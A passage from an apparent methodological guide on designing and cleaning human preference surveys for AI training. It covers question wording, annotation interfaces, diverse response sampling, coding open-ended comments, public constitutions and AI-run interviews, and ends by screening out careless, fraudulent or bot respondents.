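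"No difference" should also be a separate option from "neither is acceptable". Raters can call a tie between two excellent responses or between two harmful ones, but a developer would want to train on the first pair and discard the second.

### Five versions of one screen

Kern and colleagues ran the experiment in which the screen layout changed how many tweets people marked as offensive. In late 2022, they randomly assigned 917 American workers on Prolific to one of five versions of the screen and had them label tweets for hate speech and offensive language. In each version, three people labelled each of the same 3,000 tweets. The researchers then trained separate models on the labels from each version and tested them on 750 held-back tweets.

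| Version | Offensive | Hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
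| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

The accuracy figures average a model's success on tweets with and without the label, so guessing would score 50%.

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, as satisficing would predict. When people went through all the tweets twice, they used each label less often if it came second, and Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as a possible cause. The labels on individual tweets changed more between versions than the totals suggest. Agreement between versions on which tweets were hate speech was only 0.48 to 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

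There were no correct answers to check against, so these results don't prove that the single screen gave wrong labels. But models trained on its labels were the worst at detecting offensive language, whichever version supplied the test labels. For hate speech, the choice of version made less difference, and no layout was clearly best.

The models were versions of BERT, a small language model that predates modern chatbots, and the study didn't involve reward models. Its findings are therefore relevant to preference surveys mostly for what they show about people's answers, not about the models trained on them. A developer who asks which response is clearer, which is kinder and which is more accurate should expect different answers if the three questions share a screen than if each has its own.

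### Why suggested answers are risky

Labelling teams often save time by showing someone a suggested label and asking them to confirm it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2,784 people, who checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors in them.

Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. The extra typing made them more likely to click "correct", both when the suggestion was right and when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy was similar. It was 68%, compared with 66% for the other participants, and the difference disappeared in a fuller analysis.

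In a preference survey, any answer that respondents change to save effort is an error. If only people who choose "neither is acceptable" have to explain themselves, some will learn to choose something else. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group find errors and another correct them. The equivalent in a survey is to ask for an explanation after every answer, or after a random selection of answers.

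People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate than people who liked it. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants made no consistent difference, and neither did showing people three wrong suggestions at the start. People caught 82% of mistyped figures but only 31% of errors they could catch only by understanding the rules for what counted. Every group saw suggestions, so the study can't show how much the suggestions themselves affected people.

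Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, did include a group that saw no model suggestions, and their task was more subjective. They had 410 people label the themes in quotations from community discussions in New York and Boston. The others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama, and their answers moved strongly towards the model's. They felt more confident but were no faster. On the New York quotations, people without suggestions took 54 seconds on average and people with them took 66 to 91, though an extra question about the suggestions may explain the difference.

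Grading the models against the assisted labels raised their scores. A developer who showed respondents an AI judge's verdict and then used their answers to test the judge would raise the judge's score in the same way. Preference surveys should therefore not show respondents such verdicts.

### Responses that are too much alike

Even a perfectly worded question can measure only people's preferences among the responses they see. Suppose a response's score is the sum of what people think of its separate qualities:

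r = (weight on faith × how religious it is) + (weight on brevity × how short it is) + …

If both responses are equally secular, the faith term cancels out of the difference between their scores, so the survey can't measure how much people value religious language, no matter how many people answer.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that drew on their faith, and others a secular one. The survey will almost never offer a reply that draws on faith if the model almost never writes one.

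Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, used a survey and a set of models to test how common this problem is. They started with a pilot of about 200 people in each of five countries. Participants could describe the reply they wanted if none of the options suited them. The pilot pointed to two dimensions of values that researchers already use to compare societies. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression.

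The polling company YouGov then surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's adults on age, gender, education and region, and the United States sample also matched on race. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for travel ideas or a wedding toast, and chose from four short responses to each. Two responses took opposite positions on a dimension of values, one was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. About 70% of the prompts concerned the two main dimensions.

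The researchers scored each choice from 0 (traditional or survival) to 1 (secular or self-expression) and averaged each person's scores. They had 21 models answer the same prompts, and an AI judge based on GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one. People's scores spread out from the middle in every direction. In English, almost all the models' scores fell in the corner for secular and self-expression values. Answers in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way but less strongly, while some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

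In the headline result, the models' English answers matched the preference scores of 41% of people. The researchers calculated this figure by taking the lowest model score on each dimension and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. It doesn't mean people liked 41% of the answers.

It also doesn't mean that the other 59% would reject a typical chatbot reply. Respondents chose the default Llama response 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. With four options, random choice would give 25%. Zhang and colleagues left these choices out of the main analysis because the default usually duplicated one side of the dimension. This is reasonable for studying values, but it removes the most popular answer in most of the countries.

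It also leaves little data on each person. An American respondent saw about 14 prompts on the two main dimensions and chose the default on more than half, so only five or six choices remain, or about three per dimension. Someone choosing at random could score almost anywhere on a scale built from three choices, so some of the apparent variety is due to chance. The finding about the models is firmer, because the researchers sampled each one 20 times on every prompt. But the models, which include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are several generations old.

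### Asking for responses that differ

Developers usually get several responses to a prompt by running the same model repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of words. More randomness changes the wording of the responses more than the values they express. GPT-4o began all four of its replies to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

Zhang and colleagues asked for all four replies at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. GPT-4o's replies then included an offer of a friendly chat, a discussion of the neglected task, and a suggestion to try five minutes of work.

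On average across models, the share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented response rose from 30% to 53%. With repeated sampling, a respondent would have to read about 23 responses to have a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one. This estimate assumes that about 4% of responses to every prompt are traditional, the rate at which 15% of sets of four would contain at least one.

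To test whether models learn more from such sets, the researchers took 5,463 opening prompts from PRISM and paired them with three kinds of responses: repeated samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and deliberately different responses from the same Llama model. The AI judge picked the response that best fitted given values, such as traditional ones, and the researchers trained models on its choices. The same judge then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's, with a 50% win rate meaning that training had brought no improvement.

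These are the results for DPO, following some initial training on the chosen responses, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Value the judge preferred | One model, repeated samples | 21 models | One model, deliberately different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

Across the training methods, win rates rose from near chance to between about 70% and 90% in most cases, but for secular values they never got much above 70%. Using 21 models helped far less than asking one model for varied responses, which is evidence against the idea that PRISM's many models guaranteed a wide choice.

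No people evaluated the trained models. The same AI judge supplied the preferences used in training and evaluated the results. Zhang and colleagues reply that the experiment tests whether a model can learn a preference from a set of responses, and that the judge's preferences are adequate for this even if it sometimes misidentifies a value. That reply is fair but limited. On 120 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge was right 86% of the time for one dimension and 78% for the other. They also concede that their evidence for the weakness of ordinary sampling is stronger than their evidence for the benefits of their own method, since people's preferences vary in many ways besides these two.

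### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build *Community Alignment*, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. The comparisons came from 3,603 annotators, whom a data-labelling company hired in 2025 at $28 to $90 an hour. The 15,000 respondents to the YouGov survey, which covers the same five countries and appears in the same paper, did not contribute to the dataset.

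The annotators were recruited the way labellers are, but their instructions told them to answer as survey respondents would, relying on their own opinions and ignoring what the company or other people might value. They started with some prompts that the researchers supplied and then wrote their own. On the first turn, they chose from three deliberately different responses and one default response, and on later turns from four deliberately different ones. Each choice gives three pairwise comparisons between the chosen response and a rejected one, so the dataset holds nearly 700,000 preference comparisons of the kind DPO uses.

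Two-thirds of the choices were in languages other than English, and 44% came with a written explanation. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions divided on a single question, which they can't do with PRISM.

The sample is less representative than the YouGov one. In India, 69% of annotators were men. All of them needed some English to read the instructions, and people over 55 often needed help with the software by video call. The researchers chose a subset of 2,215 people with a better balance of age, gender and ethnicity, but couldn't balance education. The dataset is therefore good for learning which differences in responses people care about, but weaker for estimating how many people in each country hold a given preference.

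### Rewriting a flawed question

Suppose a company wants to compare a new model with its old one on the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss". The new model's reply is always on the left and is twice as long. The first draft of the survey question reads: "Our new model gives warmer advice. Do you agree that Response A is more caring and accurate than Response B? Yes / No (if no, please explain)."

1. **Remove the hint.** The first sentence tells people which answer the company wants. Without it, the question is "Do you agree that Response A is more caring and accurate than Response B?"
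2. **Stop asking for agreement.** People who say yes by habit will all favour A. The question becomes "Which response is more caring and accurate?"
3. **Ask about one thing.** A reply can be caring and wrong, and most respondents can't check advice about grief anyway. The company sends the accuracy question to specialists and asks respondents "Which response would you rather get?"
4. **Try it on a few people.** In a pilot, each person reads the question aloud and explains what they are thinking as they answer. Suppose some imagine that they are grieving, while others imagine comforting a friend. The company adds a sentence: "Imagine you had sent this message. Which response would you rather get?"
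5. **Complete the options.** The choices become "Response A", "Response B", "No difference" and "Neither is acceptable".
6. **Make every answer equally easy.** The company drops the request to explain a "no" and asks a random tenth of respondents for their reasons, whatever they chose.
7. **Change the responses.** If both replies are secular, the company has a model write several that reflect different values and keeps a default reply among them. It gives them all similar lengths, hides which model wrote them, and randomises their order.

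The company can then give each of two wordings to a random half of a small sample. With 500 people per wording, a difference of less than about six percentage points could easily be chance, so this test finds only large effects. Language models that simulate respondents can supplement the pilot but not replace it. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), rearranging the clauses of an instruction without changing its meaning moved a language model's answers by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, so a model may respond differently to wordings that people find equivalent, and vice versa.

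Consistent answers don't prove that a question is good. *LLMAdBench* (2026) measured people's preferences about adverts in chatbot responses, randomising the order of the responses and allowing ties. It randomly split its data in half and found that the two halves agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97. But a leading question would probably have produced halves that agreed just as well, because it would have biased both in the same direction.

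The rewritten question still asks people to imagine a loss, and they may want something different when they have actually suffered one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their survey, where people judged responses to prompts they hadn't written themselves. Letting people write their own prompts makes the choice more realistic, but then usually only one person judges the responses to each prompt. A developer with enough money can use both kinds of prompt, as *Community Alignment* did.

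## Using open-ended answers

When someone picks response A over response B, the record doesn't show why. One person may like A because it is shorter, and another because it takes no side on abortion. Both choices produce the same preference comparison, so a reward model can easily learn the wrong reason. A text box under the question lets people explain their choice, as Zhang and colleagues' annotators often did. People also use text boxes to raise complaints that no one thought to ask about, or to state general principles for how an AI should behave.

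Counting how many people mention a view in open-ended answers is a poor way to find out how many hold it. In late 2025, Anthropic asked about worries in two ways. For its Public Record survey (Anthropic, 2026), YouGov showed 51,993 Americans a list of 20 possible harms, and 64% were at least somewhat worried about job loss. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, described their worries in their own words, and only about 25% of the North Americans mentioned jobs or the economy.

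Claude users are probably keener on AI than most Americans, but even among people in the YouGov survey who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from the question format. People answering an open question mention what comes to mind, but they may tick other concerns when they see them listed. A developer can use open answers to find out which complaints exist, then ask everyone about them in closed questions to find out how common they are.

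### Coding the comments

Researchers call it coding when they label each comment with themes from a fixed list. The usual procedure, with a language model doing most of the labour, is:

1. Read a random sample of comments and write a list of themes, with a definition and an example for each, plus an "other" category.
2. Have two people code the same new batch of comments without consulting each other.
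3. Measure how well they agree, rewrite the definitions that caused trouble, and try again on fresh comments.
4. Give the final definitions to a language model and have it code the rest.
5. Check the model's codes against people's codes, separately for each group of respondents.

Suppose a company asks users why they disliked a response, and two people read 200 of the comments to find the ones in which users complain about being lectured.

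| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 80 | 20 |
| First coder: no | 20 | 80 |

They agree on 160 comments, or 80%. But each of them said yes half of the time, so they would have agreed on 50% by tossing coins. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible, so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

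With 200 comments, the random error is large enough that the true value could easily be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.7.

With a kappa of 0.6, each coder is right about 89% of the time, if every comment has a right code and the coders make errors independently and at the same rate, e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − e)² + e² = 0.8, which gives an e of about 0.11. That is accurate enough to say that lecturing is a common complaint and to rank it above much rarer ones, but not to report a small difference between two groups or to use one person's codes as training labels, because one in nine would be wrong.

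Under the same assumptions, only two or three of the 160 comments they agree on have the wrong code. The true number may be higher, because this estimate assumes independent errors, and two colleagues may misread the same comment in the same way. The company can use these 160 comments to test a language model, but it should also settle the other 40 by discussion and include them. Those 40 are the hardest comments, and leaving them out would make the model look more accurate than it is.

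Raw agreement is most misleading for rare themes. If two coders each find a complaint in 10 of the 200 comments but agree on only five, their raw agreement is 95%, because they also agree that 185 comments don't contain it, but kappa is only 0.47. The company should calculate kappa for each theme, since a good average can hide a theme that the coders can't identify reliably.

### Checking the model's codes by group

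Language models can code text quickly, and their published accuracy is often high. *Clio Privacy Preserving Insights into Real World AI Use* describes an Anthropic tool that recovered the mix of topics in an artificial dataset with 94% accuracy. In another test, Anthropic had an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judge whether 1,000 film reviews were positive or negative. It was right 92.4% of the time, counting its "neutral" answers as positive. But most film reviews are more clearly positive or negative than a user's remark about a refusal.

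An average can also hide a large difference between groups. Suppose 30% of comments in both English and Hindi complain about being lectured, but the model misses more of the Hindi complaints:

| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| True share of complaints | 30% | 30% |
| Complaints the model catches | 90% | 60% |
| Other comments it flags by mistake | 5% | 5% |
| Share of complaints the model reports | 30.5% | 21.5% |

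The company would conclude that Hindi speakers mind being lectured much less. If people have coded some comments from each group, it can correct the totals:

true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

For Hindi, the corrected share of complaints is (0.215 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or 30%. A hand-coded sample of 200 Hindi comments would contain about 60 complaints, enough to estimate the catch rate with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, or a 95% margin of error of about 12. The correction doesn't fix the individual labels. A developer that trains on them will still miss 40% of the Hindi complaints, so it should rewrite the model's instructions or pay people to code the Hindi comments.

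### Three ways to train on what people wrote

The simplest approach is to use the codes as labels. For example, a developer can train a classifier on responses that users found preachy, then lower the reward whenever the classifier detects the same fault in a new response.

A developer can also use a comment to improve the response it describes. If someone writes "it told me to see a doctor three times", the developer can give a language model the response and the comment and ask for a revision. The original and revised responses then form a new preference comparison. Because they differ mainly in the fault the person described, the reason for the preference is much clearer than in an ordinary pair. Someone still has to check that the revision is better, ideally the person who complained. Training on these comparisons may not help, since Liu and colleagues had mixed results when they trained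 models on users' complaints.

Finally, the developer can turn comments into written rules. A rule applies to every response the system gives, including those no respondent saw, so a few sentences from the public can greatly influence the system. A mistake in interpreting those sentences also affects every response.

### A constitution from a public panel

Constitutional AI is a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. A language model receives a principle from a written list, called a constitution, and uses it to choose between two responses. Its choices replace human preference comparisons in training. Anthropic's staff had compiled the constitution for Claude, but in 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried to get one from the public.

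Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the process:

1. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data.
2. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements, using a website called Polis. They had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants contributed 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes.
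3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot had no means of doing so.
4. They took the statements with the broadest support until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution.
5. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

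The finished constitution had 75 clauses. To measure how broadly participants supported a statement, the researchers used software to sort them into two groups by how they voted, then multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other that agreed. The lowest score among the statements chosen was 0.723.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this objection by multiplying the groups' levels of support. Suppose one group has 80% of the participants and the other has 20%, and 95% of the first group and 30% of the second support a statement. The statement has 82% support overall, but its score is only 0.285 (0.95 × 0.30), so it fails.

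However, the method protects only minorities that form their own voting group. Suppose 5% of participants are disabled, they are spread evenly over both groups, and all of them oppose a statement that everyone else supports. The statement would still score 0.90 (0.95 × 0.95) and pass easily. Chance also affects which statements pass when scores are near the cut-off. Each statement received at most about 140 votes, so a score of 0.72 has a random error of around 0.05. The median statement scored 0.70.

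About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, but the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Human raters saw little difference between the models, though the one trained on Anthropic's constitution had a small lead on harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

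The public model's answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 points less like those of Americans in every political group than the other model's, probably because the public's wish for impartiality led it to decline to give an opinion more often. But when the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

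These differences fit the two constitutions, but they don't show that the model follows each clause. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated this for any such model. The constitution also gives no guidance for when two clauses conflict. Participants voted on each statement separately, so someone could support both free speech and avoiding offence without saying which matters more.

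The models are now several generations old, but the clauses are still useful for testing. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used the clauses to judge models trained on feedback from different selections of PRISM's raters. A developer could likewise keep a public constitution out of training and use it to check a model that learned from preference comparisons.

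### Comparing the public's views with OpenAI's rules

OpenAI already had a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) had about 1,000 people in 19 countries judge responses to prompts on which opinions might differ. Participants had to read English but could write in their native language. Each saw five to 20 prompts with four responses per prompt, three of them written to reflect different opinions. They ranked the responses, explained their choices, scored a list of criteria and wrote criteria of their own.

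OpenAI then had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses by the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of responses, chance alone would give 50%, so the agreement corrected for chance is 0.6, the same as in the lecturing example. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

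The company tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In the first, a model read the rankings and explanations, proposed changes to the Spec, and kept the changes that brought the rankings closer to people's. In the second, a researcher read the answers and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's explanations supported those changes. For one conversation, the researcher recognised that people would want the AI to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read every answer in a much larger survey.

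OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. It distinguished clarifications, where people wanted what the Spec already intended, from changes of principle. It was less willing to change the rules with the highest authority, and was cautious where a response that suits one person could harm others. Participants had judged each response on its own, without considering the effects of political persuasion targeted at millions of people. They also hadn't weighed children's safety or emotional dependence when they judged erotica.

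This is a good reason not to turn survey answers directly into rules. It also means OpenAI decided which of the public's wishes to grant. The company didn't show participants the final proposals, so it can't be sure it understood their answers. A short second survey could have asked each person whether the proposed rule was what they meant.

### Interviews run by AI

Researchers can't ask follow-up questions through a text box. In December 2025, Anthropic introduced Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that interviews people in writing for 10 to 15 minutes (Anthropic, 2025). Researchers and Claude agree on a plan, Claude asks the questions and follows up on answers, and then both analyse the transcripts.

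| Study | People interviewed | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| First test, 2025 | 1,250 professionals | Websites for paid online tasks |
| Hopes and fears, December 2025 | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries | Invitation to account holders, open for a week |
| Wellbeing, March 2026 | 2,192 Claude users | Planned for a small subset of users |
| Wellbeing, six months later | 624 of the same users | Return interview |

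Follow-up questions can change the answer. Many of the 80,508 people began by saying they wanted to get more work done. When Claude asked what that would make possible, some talked about having more time with their families. A closed question would probably have recorded these people as wanting productivity. Anthropic could also go back to the same transcripts with new questions, as it did a month later for *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026).

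Interviews are no better than other surveys at finding out what people do. In the first test, 65% said they mainly worked together with AI and 35% said they mainly handed tasks over to it. In Claude's usage logs, 47% of tasks were done together and 49% were handed over. The samples differed, but people may also prefer to describe themselves as in charge. Participants also knew they were talking to an AI about AI, which could have affected their answers.

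The newest study also shows why it helps to combine interviews with ratings. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published on 2 December, found that people's wellbeing was more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. A Chinese summary, 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), adds that 80% of those interviewed about their skills said they had improved a skill or learned a new one. Yet among participants who returned after six months, the average rating of their own competence fell from 4.21 to 4.12. A developer who read only the interviews might have missed this decline, while the ratings alone wouldn't show which skills people thought they were losing, such as programming, writing and independent thinking.

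Anthropic's terms for the December 2025 interviews allow it to use the answers to improve its models. For interviews after 23 March 2026, Anthropic may also combine people's answers with summaries of how they use Claude, which should help it find differences between what they say and what they do. According to its *Societal Impacts* page, such research leads to changes in Claude's behaviour and to new tests. The connection between people's answers and the model's behaviour is much looser here than in *Collective Constitutional AI*, where an outsider can trace a clause to the votes for it.

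### Whose words get through

People who write easily can have too much influence. Suppose 20% of both graduates and non-graduates dislike being lectured, but half of the graduates who feel this way mention it, compared with a quarter of the non-graduates. The complaint will appear in 10% of graduates' comments and 5% of non-graduates' comments, so graduates will seem twice as likely to dislike being lectured. Counting each person once per theme stops long comments from counting several times, but it doesn't help people who wrote nothing. Voting gives those people a say. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, someone who never wrote a statement could still help to choose the rules, although the people who wrote statements decided what there was to vote on.

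Rare views can disappear even earlier, when researchers write the list of themes. Of the 80,508 people Anthropic interviewed, 13.7% mainly wanted AI to help them grow or feel better, and about 5% of those, roughly 550 people or 0.7% of the total, wanted a romantic connection with an AI. A random sample of 200 interviews would have about a one-in-four chance of including none of them, and the theme might then be left off the list. To reduce this risk, researchers can read extra comments from small groups at the start and regularly look through whatever the model codes as "other".

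Training may also bias the model that codes the answers toward some readings. OpenAI acknowledges that its ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it applied the Model Spec. Some of the 80% agreement may therefore reflect what people generally like rather than the Spec. Anthropic used Claude to interview people about AI and then to score how positive they were. Claude classed 67% of the 80,508 people as positive, and 80% of those in the March study. These scores may be accurate, but a company shouldn't rely on its own model to judge how positive people are about AI.

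A developer can test for this kind of bias by having another company's model code the same comments, then asking people who don't know which model gave which code to settle the differences. The developer can also change the product's name in a few hundred comments, for example from Claude to ChatGPT, and have its own model score them again. If the scores change, the model is responding to the name as well as to what people wrote.

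## Detecting careless, dishonest and automated answers

Some survey answers come from people who didn't read the question, some from people who lied about themselves to qualify, and some from software. How much they distort a result depends on how common the true answer is. Suppose 8% of respondents click at random on a question with two options. Half of them land on each option, so:

reported share = 0.92 × true share + 0.04

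Many people in Pew's opt-in samples said yes to everything. If 8% of a sample does this, the result of a yes/no question is distorted more than if they answered at random, because all 8% choose the same option instead of splitting between the two.

| True share | Reported if 8% click at random | Reported if 8% always say yes |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68.4% | 72.4% |
| 20% | 22.4% | 26.4% |
| 2% | 5.8% | 9.8% |

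Random clicking barely changes a 70% preference, but it makes a view held by 2% of people look as if about 6% hold it. Two-thirds of the people who appear to hold that view clicked at random. In 2020, the CDC reported from an online study that Americans were drinking bleach to prevent COVID-19. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, attempts to repeat the study revealed serious problems with the data. A developer who asks how many users have followed dangerous advice from a chatbot could make the same mistake.

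Random answers also make near-unanimous preferences look weaker in a reward model's training data. If 98% of people prefer a polite refusal to an insulting one, the gap between their Bradley–Terry scores is 3.9. If 8% of respondents click at random, only 94% of answers favour the polite refusal and the gap falls to 2.8, so the model learns to penalise the insult less than people would want.

### Before the survey

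A company that surveys its own users can send each account a link that works only once. Anyone who recruits strangers knows less about who is responding. The Survey Data Quality Lab's *data quality hub*, a website that compares survey platforms, lists several automated checks, such as whether two respondents share a device or an internet (IP) address and whether the address is outside the target country.

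Respondents' location matters because paid surveys attract people who don't qualify for them. Leib Litman, co-founder of CloudResearch, and several colleagues studied poor data from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). According to the Association for Psychological Science, they showed problem respondents pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, and 96% gave the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. Video calls confirmed that people were behind accounts that looked like bots. The team also found social networks where people traded tips on getting into surveys, and Facebook posts offering MTurk accounts for sale. If these people compared chatbot responses, a developer would record their preferences as American, even if the preferences were sincere.

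The most thorough protection is two-stage recruitment, which Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, recommend after comparing online participants with AI agents and with people in a laboratory. Researchers first recruit broadly for a baseline study, then invite only the people who gave good answers to the main one. A developer could do it like this:

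1. Pay a broad sample to take a two-minute survey containing profile questions, some attention checks and one or two preference comparisons.
2. Set the pass mark before looking at anyone's preferences.
3. Invite the people who passed to the main survey.
4. Compare the people who took the main survey with everyone else in the baseline, on both their profiles and their preferences.

The last step is the main advantage over removing people later. Screening and dropout before the second survey can both skew a sample, but the baseline answers show in which direction.

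Screening people with a short baseline survey saves money only if the main survey is long enough. At PRISM's rate of £9 an hour, a two-minute baseline costs 30 pence a person, or £450 for 1,500 people. If 5% of them are careless and the checks catch 90% of those, the developer avoids paying about 68 people £10.50 each for a 70-minute task, which saves about £710. With a five-minute main survey, the saving would be only about £50, so it would be cheaper to put the checks in the main survey itself.

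Some platforms do this vetting for everyone. CloudResearch vetted about 165,000 MTurk workers, approving 100,000 and blocking 65,000. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality on MTurk* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2023) compared 900 people from the approved group, the blocked group and a standard MTurk sample on the same tests. Approved workers understood more of what they read, passed more attention checks and answered more consistently. One of the researchers, Litman, is from CloudResearch, so the company was partly testing its own product, but the researchers registered their plan in advance.

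### During the survey

A typical attention check is an instruction to choose the leftmost option. In a preference survey, a comparison with an obvious answer is a less conspicuous check. For example, the prompt might be "How long should I boil an egg?", with one response that gives a time and another that explains how to renew a passport. Anyone who reads both will choose the first.

Someone who clicks at random still picks the better answer in an easy pair, where one answer is clearly better, half of the time, so one easy pair isn't enough to detect them. Careful people might also get some easy pairs wrong, say 3%, perhaps by clicking the wrong button.

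| Rule for passing | Random clickers caught | Careful people wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Four pairs, no mistakes | 94% | 11% |
| Four pairs, at most one mistake | 69% | 0.5% |
| Six pairs, at most one mistake | 89% | 1% |

With only four pairs, the developer has to choose between missing careless respondents and losing careful ones. Adding two more pairs largely solves the problem and takes perhaps a minute of each person's time. Allowing a mistake is also fairer. Justin Sulik, a psychologist who studies online data, told the Association for Psychological Science that a momentary lapse doesn't mean someone's data are poor. Stagnaro and colleagues found that early checks didn't make samples less representative, which is reassuring, but the finding applies to two simple checks, not to a long series of them.

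Researchers can also repeat a comparison later with the two responses swapped. Someone who always picks the left will contradict themselves, and a random clicker will do so half of the time. Honest people also contradict themselves when the choice is close, as the mismatches between people's ratings and rankings in PRISM-X suggest. Researchers should therefore repeat pairs on which the respondent had a strong preference, such as slider ratings of 80 and 30.

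Response times reveal people who answered too quickly to have read the text. Even at 400 words a minute, which is faster than most adults read, two 50-word responses take 15 seconds to read, so an answer after three seconds is almost certainly careless. An answer after ten minutes may only mean that the person was interrupted. The minimum time should depend on the length of each pair, since a fixed minimum will be too strict for short responses or too lenient for long ones.

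Survey software can record how a written answer was entered. The Survey Data Quality Lab counts an answer as typed if there was at least one keystroke, no pasting, and no jump of more than 50 characters without matching keystrokes. Someone who dictates into a phone may fail this check, so it is better used with other evidence than alone. To look for AI-written answers, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, used a narrower rule. They flagged people who either copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, or pasted something into every written question. They told participants in the consent form that they would record typing, clicks and IP addresses.

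### After the survey

Patterns across a person's answers can reveal carelessness that the other checks missed. If the software randomises the sides, a careful reader has no reason to choose the left response every time. With ten comparisons, though, about one honest person in 500 will choose the same side every time by chance, so a survey of 1,000 honest people will contain about two of them. With 20 comparisons the chance is about one in 500,000, and the developer can safely remove anyone who does it. Giving every response the same slider score is weaker evidence, because some people do think all four are equally good.

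Duplicate IP addresses can be legitimate, since students in one building or members of one family may share one. The Survey Data Quality Lab therefore flags a location only when at least five responses share the same coordinates. It also compares device fingerprints, which combine details of a device's settings and, unlike cookies, still work after someone resets the browser. In Xu and Malkin's study, none of the Prolific participants had closely related IP addresses, but 41% of those from MTurk did, which is far too many for shared housing to explain.

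Impossible combinations of answers expose people who say yes to everything, as in Pew's questions about government benefits. Other researchers ask whether people have eaten at a restaurant that doesn't exist, and a chatbot company could similarly put an invented product in its list of AI tools. Someone who says no to everything would pass these checks, so the list also needs an item to which everyone should say yes. An online survey can ask, for example, whether the person has used the internet this week.

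An unusual opinion should not count as a sign of carelessness. Some quality checks score people by how often they agree with the majority, which removes people who honestly disagree along with those who click at random.

### The British vaping consultation

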